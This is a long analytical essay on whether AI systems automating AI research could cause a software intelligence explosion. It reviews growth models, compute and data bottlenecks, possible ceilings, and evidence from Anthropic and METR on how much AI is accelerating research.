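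A fixed stock of chips also doesn't rule out large gains. A leading company would still have today's compute, so if its AI systems found a design as superior to the transformer as the transformer was to the LSTM, the company would get the full large-scale benefit immediately. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are little help in predicting how often that would happen. They got their 2023 figures by extrapolating to compute budgets many thousands of times larger than those in their experiments, so small errors in the slopes would change the figures considerably. They also didn't test training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023.

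### Work that only people can do

If AI could do most research tasks but not all, human work would be scarce as well as compute. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research in any field as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result. His model has three main quantities: the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The last is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks.

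Jones takes a σ of 0.5 as his main example and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast. Automating human tasks has a much larger effect. With infinitely good machines, automating 25% of the tasks that people do now would raise the maximum speed-up to 4 times, and automating 90% would raise it to 225 times.

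These limits are too high for a software explosion, because Jones assumes that a laboratory can spend the money it saves on automated tasks on the other tasks. If it couldn't shift any resources, the limit of 2.25 would be 1.5. A company with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed research staff would be somewhere in between, since it could reassign its staff but not hire more.

As evidence of strong bottlenecks, Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It implies a σ of about 0.5 in the median field, though it looked at differences between members of research teams, not at machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that he could not invert by hand in a lifetime, while his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate. But he expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously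 in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as software design. AI research fits that description only partly, because it also requires experiments.

Jones asks how much faster research would go at a given level of automation. In a software explosion that level would itself rise as AI improved. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with two quantities that depend on the level of AI technology, A:

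share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

output per unit of compute on automated tasks = c × A^η

The exponent μ describes how quickly AI takes over new tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability. The exponent η describes how quickly it gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The research staff and the compute for running AI systems are both fixed, and tasks are complements, with a σ below 1. Progress then keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold together:

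efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that r exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI systems. Without enough efficiency growth, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. The capability condition is that each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the limit that human work places on research. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks eventually slow research down. However much AI labour is available, research cannot exceed what the staff could do alone, multiplied by the human share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1−σ). If σ is 0.5 and people are still needed for 10% of tasks, this limit is 100 times the staff's own output.

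An explosion in this model therefore doesn't require full automation. People are always needed, but progress can still accelerate if their share of the work shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a model that also includes hardware, but they note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He infers from the time people needed for METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the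 remaining work. With a σ of 0.61, capability returns come to 3.45.

He then drew the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges he considers consistent with published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, the capability condition alone in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He considers it a more robust result that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws.

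That result depends on some weak inputs. His estimate of efficiency growth combines four sources, and half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Used alone, that source would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, while the scale-independent gains measured by Gundlach and colleagues, which get a sixth of the weight, would put them at about 0.1. The estimate of how quickly AI takes over human work relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. It also assumes that length alone determines whether AI can do a task. If people remain necessary for some short tasks, such as deciding which of two research directions looks more promising, the human share of the work would shrink more slowly than the trend in task length implies.

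Tadepalli's model also explicitly leaves out compute for experiments, so his 49% applies only if experiments are not a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, software progress could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### Where automatic checks can replace human data

Language models have learned mainly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues say new internet data will probably arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

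Developers can get more out of existing text by selecting it better, though past gains seem modest. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a substitute for human examples. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which succeeded, and the model learns from the results. This works because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution, or run code and see whether it passes its tests. The model can therefore keep learning after it surpasses the people who might have taught it.

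Much of AI research allows the same kind of check. An AI agent can change a training method, train a small model with it and measure whether the model learned faster. But each check is an experiment, so automatic feedback eases the shortage of data by using more compute. Confirming that a gain holds at the frontier would still need a large training run.

In biology, feedback often has to come from the physical world, where it is slower, noisier or more expensive. An AI system can propose thousands of drug candidates in an hour, but somebody still has to test them on cells, animals and eventually patients. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely learning from automatic checks will generalise. If it doesn't generalise far, a software explosion could produce systems that are vastly better at programming, mathematics and AI research but have improved much less in fields that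 depend on laboratory experiments.

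## When and how would a software explosion level off?

Even if none of these shortages stops software progress, the time each round of improvement takes would still limit how fast software can get better. Total improvement would also be limited, because there is presumably a best possible program for any given chip.

### Rounds of improvement

The growth equation leaves out the time limit because it treats progress as continuous, with each gain speeding up research immediately. This lets software in Chan and colleagues' accelerating example double infinitely many times in about 19 months, so its growth curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord asks whether this could still happen if progress came in separate rounds, each of which had to finish before its gains could help with the next.

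Each round adds only a finite amount, so progress could become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fitted into that time. Their generation times would have to shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

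The rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If they take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, their total length still grows without limit. Ord puts the full requirement into a theorem. Growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if infinitely many rounds take a finite time in total and their improvements add up to infinity. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the amount by which it raises capability A, the two conditions are

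ΣT_n is finite, and ΣΔA_n is infinite

Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. A starts at 1 and grows to 2, 8, and then 2,048. After the fourth round, just over two months in, it has more than 600 digits. This growth still has no asymptote, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity.

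In the other case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A rises from 1 to about 2.8 after three rounds, and is only about 400 after 99 months. But all the rounds together take about 100.6 months, so A does have an asymptote. The growth without an asymptote is far faster for over eight years, so an asymptote in a model is a poor guide to how much would change within a few years.

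Ord expects generation times to stop falling at some minimum, because the quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. For example, an AI agent could take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. But redesigning it repeatedly around the same model would probably soon stop helping.

If rounds stop getting shorter but each still improves software by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord describes how an explosion could unfold in that case. At first, people do the research and software improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine speed. Finally, software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

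Suppose each round doubles the efficiency of software, the first takes three months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If rounds had no minimum length, infinitely many would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, they stop getting shorter after the eleventh, which ends just under 21 months in, when software is about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, compared with about threefold today.

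Software progress could therefore stop accelerating without leveling off. A minimum generation time would prevent the most extreme growth, but software could keep improving very quickly until something else slowed it down. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans would make in a decade.

### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model takes three months, which makes it hard for rounds of software improvement to keep getting shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

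By one rough estimate, ignoring retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a more capable one. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer, because each doubling of the pace now requires six doublings of software instead of five. The proportional delay is larger when the explosion would otherwise be faster. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

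A spreadsheet model in the same note gives longer delays. It starts with a system that can do all AI research, took 100 days to train and improves algorithms about ten times as fast as people do now. Half of the compute then goes to searching for better algorithms, and the other half to continually retraining the system. The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity in the model, though a real explosion would hit some limit before then.

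| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

These delays are longer because the spreadsheet assumes that training still takes 100 days (or 30) when progress is already ten times as fast as today, while the simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Retraining would therefore be a bigger obstacle if full automation came suddenly. If the first run takes about three months, Forethought considers it unlikely that an explosion would finish within ten months, unless developers found large improvements that don't require a new model.

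The 20% estimate assumes that a run with half the computation takes half the time. If companies can't spread the work over their chips well enough for that, retraining could slow the explosion much more. Shortening runs also uses up some of the room for improvement. Cutting a three-month run to one day takes about six and a half halvings, so it would use up almost two orders of magnitude of training efficiency that could otherwise have gone into more capable models.

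Forethought's calculations predate Ord's paper and don't include a minimum training time. With such a minimum, progress would accelerate as Forethought describes until training runs could get no shorter, and then settle into the steady exponential growth Ord describes.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The growth equation also implies that a large enough research workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. For example, he argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot-making factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

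Trammell, Head of Economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem, work on it at the same time and combine their results. The scarcer of the two inputs limits the speed of research. If a company can run a million automated researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, software that lets it run two million would not speed up its research until coordination improved.

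Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen at once. Training runs and experiments include many computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions are promising. Automated researchers should find this coordination much easier than people do, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that the switch from human to automated research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But the number would still be finite, and raising it further would itself take research.

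The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard models still hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion could still happen, but more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise software's growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that software progress would explode, though in Trammell's model an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

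Past data do little to distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the scarcer input, so history contains few examples of the other limit. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show how many agents can work on the task before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

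Trammell does not claim that this limit must delay an explosion, since automated researchers could also become more intelligent or think in more varied ways.

If the limit did cause a slowdown, more chips of the same kind would let a company run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't speed up computations that have to happen in order. Faster chips would reduce the time those computations take.

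### How much better could software get?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The estimate covers training efficiency and sets aside regulation and other human constraints. They describe the essay as a rough research note.

The first estimate compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10^24 operations, or 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years. A model two generations beyond GPT-4 would take about 10^29 operations to train if training runs grew as much as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If that model, once trained, got as much out of each operation as a brain does, its training would be about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. Software would then have room to improve by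 at least five orders of magnitude.

The other part concerns improvements beyond the brain. People spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and they could learn from much better material. Brains also have to satisfy biological constraints, people have to coordinate through language, and evolution searches blindly. Davidson and colleagues add 4 to 12 OOMs for these limitations, giving a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. At the present rate of about threefold a year, software would take 27 years to improve by 13 OOMs.

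The first five OOMs depend on the model chosen for the comparison. If a system trained with 10^27 operations could already do AI research as well as people, it would be only three OOMs less efficient than human learning. The figure for the brain is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how many computer operations a brain's activity is equivalent to. An error of two OOMs in that figure would change the result by two OOMs.

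A lifetime of learning also builds on a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. AI researchers would have to discover an equally good starting point. Finding one would use research compute rather than training compute, so it wouldn't lower the limit on training efficiency, but it could make that limit much harder to reach.

The 4 to 12 OOMs beyond the brain are more speculative. Better study material would help less than the estimate suggests if people learn most of what they know outside of study. Children spend much of their first decade learning how the world around them works, and evolution has probably made at least the early years of this learning quite efficient. If it took up a tenth of the lifetime total and couldn't be shortened, even perfect schooling would save only one OOM.

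A single number may also be the wrong way to describe the limit, because some improvements save proportionally more compute on larger problems. Suppose one method's compute use grows with the square of the input's length, and researchers replace it with a method whose compute use grows in proportion to the length. If the two use the same compute on one item, the new method needs a thousandth of the compute for 1,000 items and a millionth for a million items. How much further software can improve then depends on which problems people want AI to solve.

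Some of these objections would raise the estimate and others would lower it, so they are better reasons to widen the range than to move its midpoint. Even with only three OOMs up to the human level and four beyond it, the total improvement would be ten-million-fold. It is therefore quite possible that something else will slow software progress before it reaches the physical ceiling.

### Would there be a warning?

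The usual way to model growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, which adds a brake to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the second term catches up with the first and growth stops. Ord suggests that explosive growth could run into a similar brake. For example:

dA/dt = kA² − kA³/K

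Suppose A starts at 1, the ceiling is 1,000 and the first doubling takes six months. Without the brake, A would reach infinity after 12 months. With the brake, A passes 100 shortly before then, less than two days later than it otherwise would. Someone measuring progress up to that point would see almost no sign of the ceiling, although it is only ten times higher. About four days after the 12-month mark, A reaches 99% of the ceiling and growth has nearly stopped. A real explosion couldn't level off this abruptly if each round took weeks, but the example shows how closely growth towards a ceiling can resemble growth without one.

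Software progress could also slow long before it neared the ceiling, if r fell as the remaining improvements became harder to find. The table shows what would happen if r fell linearly with each OOM of progress, reaching zero at the ceiling. It assumes a λ of 0.7 and full automation on a fixed stock of chips. Two of the starting values, 1.2 and 3.6, are the centre and the upper end of Davidson and Houlden's range for r.

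| r at the start | Ceiling | Software gain when acceleration ends | Pace at that point compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs | 1.1 times |
| 1.2 | 13 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 5 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 13 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs | 25 times |
| 3.6 | 5 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs | 19 times |
| 3.6 | 13 OOMs | 9.4 OOMs | about 2,200 times |

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2, that happens after software has improved 150-fold, even if the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude away, and the pace of progress never rises more than about 40% above its starting level. That starting level could be much faster than today's pace. A distant ceiling allows dramatic acceleration only if r starts well above 1.

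In the case with an r of 1.2 and a ceiling of 13 OOMs, if software initially doubles in a month, as in Forethought's spreadsheet, it gains four OOMs in about 11 months. The next two and a half OOMs take about a year and a half, and the one and a half after that take about seven years. More than nine years after full automation, software would have gained eight OOMs and would be improving very slowly. To people at the time this would be a plateau, although the remaining five OOMs could in principle make software another 100,000 times as efficient.

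The straight-line decline in r is only an assumption. If r stayed nearly constant until software was close to its limit, growth would look more like the explosive curve until then, and it would peak higher and stop more suddenly than with a straight-line decline. We can't tell from the historical estimates of r which is closer to the truth, because each one averages over a period when software was presumably far from any limit.

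### Lower ceilings

Ord lists several ceilings, not all of them physical, at which software progress might stop. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. Below that is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. An explosion would level off below both ceilings if it first exhausted what silicon chips can do.

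Progress could also level off by reaching the limits of the current algorithmic paradigm. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same chips. If so, software would level off below the 13 OOMs unless AI researchers found a different approach. An explosion might also stall because of flaws in the system that started it, or because its software became too large and complicated to keep improving. Explosions that began with different systems could then end at very different levels.

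Training data could also limit progress, especially in fields where much of the knowledge is hard to put into words. A system might be extremely intelligent and still lack skills it had no data to learn from. Forethought examined several versions of this objection, including the worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It was sceptical that a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, but some skills could still stay well behind as overall progress sped up.

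Ord also argues that some measures of progress can rise to infinity while the ability behind them stays limited. If a system's error rate on a certain kind of task falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. He thinks effective compute may have the same weakness, because performance may level off on tasks where no program can check the answer. A company could then have practically unlimited effective compute and still lack AI that outperforms people at everything.

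## Is the software loop sustaining itself yet?

A software explosion can only level off after it has started, and people disagree about whether one has. AI systems already speed up AI research, but AI companies also keep hiring staff and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

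### How strong the loop would have to be

Their test follows a gain in capability once around the loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, the extra effort makes software more efficient, and more efficient software makes the next AI more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software efficiency) > 1

The second and third terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues get r = 1 by assuming that software efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments all roughly triple each year.

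They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency is worth the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

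The real gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. In the system card (the technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. If AI went from giving no benefit to quadrupling productivity over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, or three fifths of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold rise in research effort.

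Even 9% is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be equally well off with no AI and a staff that did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing, noting that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

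Labour is also only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and compute two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is a gain of about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how fast software improves. The table shows the threshold recalculated using other published estimates of that speed, with everything else unchanged.

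| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much companies spend on it.

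They conclude that the loop is not currently sustaining itself, but they call the calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest point.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, meaning Claude does the work itself with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put that share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. In its September post, Anthropic puts it at under 1% in February and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

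Doing a quarter of the work implies only a modest gain in speed. If that work used to take up 26% of researchers' time and Claude now does it without taking any of their time, they can spend all of it on the other 74%, and the research goes at most 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if compute for experiments doesn't grow as well. Claude's share could even rise without freeing anyone's time, if it mostly led extra experiments that nobody would have run before.

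The speed-up can also be large when AI leads only a small share of the work. If people direct a project and AI helps with every step, AI leads none of the work, but the project may take half as long.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI has reached this milestone by its own measurements. But according to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The milestone is based on the difficulty of tasks AI can do, so OpenAI could reach it with little change in the pace of research if choosing the tasks and checking the results took most of the time.

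Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out what this increase implies if a line of code is still worth as much as before. In all his models, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous, since AI can easily write long-winded code.

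### Is the loop far too weak?

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a much smaller gap from the staff survey, but their method is compatible with Naam's range under more sceptical assumptions about the inputs. It gives a fivefold gap if labour has a weight of one third, and a wider one if the staff overstated their productivity.

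Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each further gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up, and continued progress will need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

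We would expect costs to rise if ideas were getting harder to find, but rising costs don't show that r is below 1. The short tasks are stronger evidence about the present than about next year, because the length of task that AI can complete has been growing quickly. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude choose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat the human choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This matters because the need for judgement about what to try next is among the factors most likely to keep people in the loop.

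The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research very suddenly, as it did at mathematics. He thinks both fields reward enormous persistence in finding easy gains. One reason for doubt, listed by Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI agents working alone on an algorithm often find some gains quickly and then run into steeply diminishing returns. Unlike most mathematics, AI research also depends on compute for experiments.

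### A doubling inside Anthropic

Evidence soon appeared against Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the card puts the overall speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation that used Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff.

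METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain than that interval implies and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

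METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not start growing faster. Staff told METR's investigators that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people and less, so far, from autonomous work.

If these figures are right, software progress sped up more than total progress did. For example, if compute and software had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept contributing at its old rate, software's contribution would have to triple for total progress to double.

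Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's own caveats. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on unreleased models, and Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up without them. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a road map. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

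METR's investigators saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though they changed their minds several times and are not confident. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if labour were the only input to research and fewer than about 4.5 ECI points separated the two models. But METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

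The investigation makes it more likely that the loop is already strong enough to matter. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, even if no faster than before. AI could double the pace of research and then speed it up further only if more chips were added.

### Why the public trend doesn't settle it

The public ECI shows no comparable change. According to Epoch AI, it has risen at a roughly steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two indices may differ because they cover different tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He gives Anthropic's more weight because he considers coding agents more important for starting a feedback loop. If his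 guess is right, the acceleration in coding would be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the ECI's growth rate had already roughly doubled in early 2024, well before AI led any noticeable share of AI research. So a doubling of the growth rate is not by itself evidence of feedback.

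A steady trend isn't evidence against feedback either, because the index measures the combined effect of software and compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, fivefold growth adds about 10.5 of the index's 14 points a year, leaving 3.5 for software. If compute growth slowed to threefold a year and the index kept rising at 14 points, compute would add only about 7 points and software the other 7. Software's contribution would have doubled with no change in the index's growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues say data on training compute are scarce for models since 2024, so a shift of this size could go unnoticed.

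The same arithmetic casts doubt on the most favourable row of the table. Software that improved tenfold a year would add 15 points, more than the whole observed rise, even before counting any gains from compute. Either the tenfold estimate is too high, or doubling software efficiency raises the index less than doubling compute does. The second possibility would raise the threshold again.

It may not be possible to separate the contributions of software and compute if new algorithms work only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either software efficiency or compute, whichever is lower. Better software then helps only while there is enough compute to use it. While both grow, researchers would credit much of the progress to software, but if compute stopped growing, capability would soon stop growing too. But researchers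 may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use those chips better.

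## What would AI-designed chips add after software slows?

After a software plateau, AI companies would have many AI systems that could gain less and less by improving their own code. Some could work on chips instead. Better chips would let a company run more copies of the same AI software, and the extra copies could do more chip research.

### From a better design to more compute

Unlike better software, which a company can copy onto every chip it owns, a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in its data centres. Factories have to make new chips and data centres have to install them before AI systems have more compute for the next round of research.

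The delay depends on what AI has improved. Forethought distinguishes several kinds of chip research, with rough estimates of how quickly each takes effect.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before printing starts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs (Nvidia) | Often nothing, because existing production lines can print the new design | Often none |
| Manufacturing processes (TSMC) | Manufacturers fit the new process into their factories | Months |
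| Lithography machines, which print the circuits (ASML) | Suppliers build the new machines and factories install them | However long building and installing them takes |
| Basic materials science | Engineers turn a discovery into a working process | Sometimes very long |

In every case, printing a useful stock of chips then takes many more months.

Even a design that goes into production immediately raises total compute gradually. Suppose the world's stock of compute is on course to grow 3.3-fold this year, as it has recently. The new chips then supply 2.3 times as much compute as the old ones. If a new design makes each new chip twice as powerful, the stock grows 5.6-fold instead, which is only 70% more compute than there would have been. The gain would be smaller if factories were adding chips more slowly, because old chips would make up more of the total.

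Forethought doesn't expect the slow kinds of research to determine the overall pace of progress, because AI would probably automate the fast kinds first, and the resulting progress could shorten delays in the slow ones. Forethought also considers basic materials science a minor driver of chip progress. But it counts ASML's research among the larger drivers, so an important source of better chips depends on building machines.

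### Solomonoff's model

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models a loop of this kind. The model fits the period after a software plateau quite well, because its AI researchers grow in number only as computers get cheaper.

When Solomonoff wrote, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once AI systems had doubled the research capacity of the computer science community. Ord's simplified version starts at that point, with doublings that take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and reaches infinity after four years.

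Solomonoff's own version also includes the cost of buying the computers:

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = k × c

Here c is the size of the research community, including AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, and an R of 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human research community in a year at the starting price. The constant k is 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays the same size. In the first equation, spending adds AI researchers, and adds more as computers get cheaper. In the second, the researchers make computers cheaper.

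By Solomonoff's calculation, c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget, R, to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity to mean that the equations stop applying, but thought the community could very plausibly grow 100-fold within the 11 years when R is 0.1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computers wouldn't have to improve exponentially to fit endless generations into a finite time, as Ord explains. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the research for successive generations takes 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the original time. All the generations together take about 1.6 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

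Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. Chip improvements get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers doesn't keep cutting costs at a constant rate. Chip research needs laboratories and test equipment as well as thinking, and chips have physical limits.

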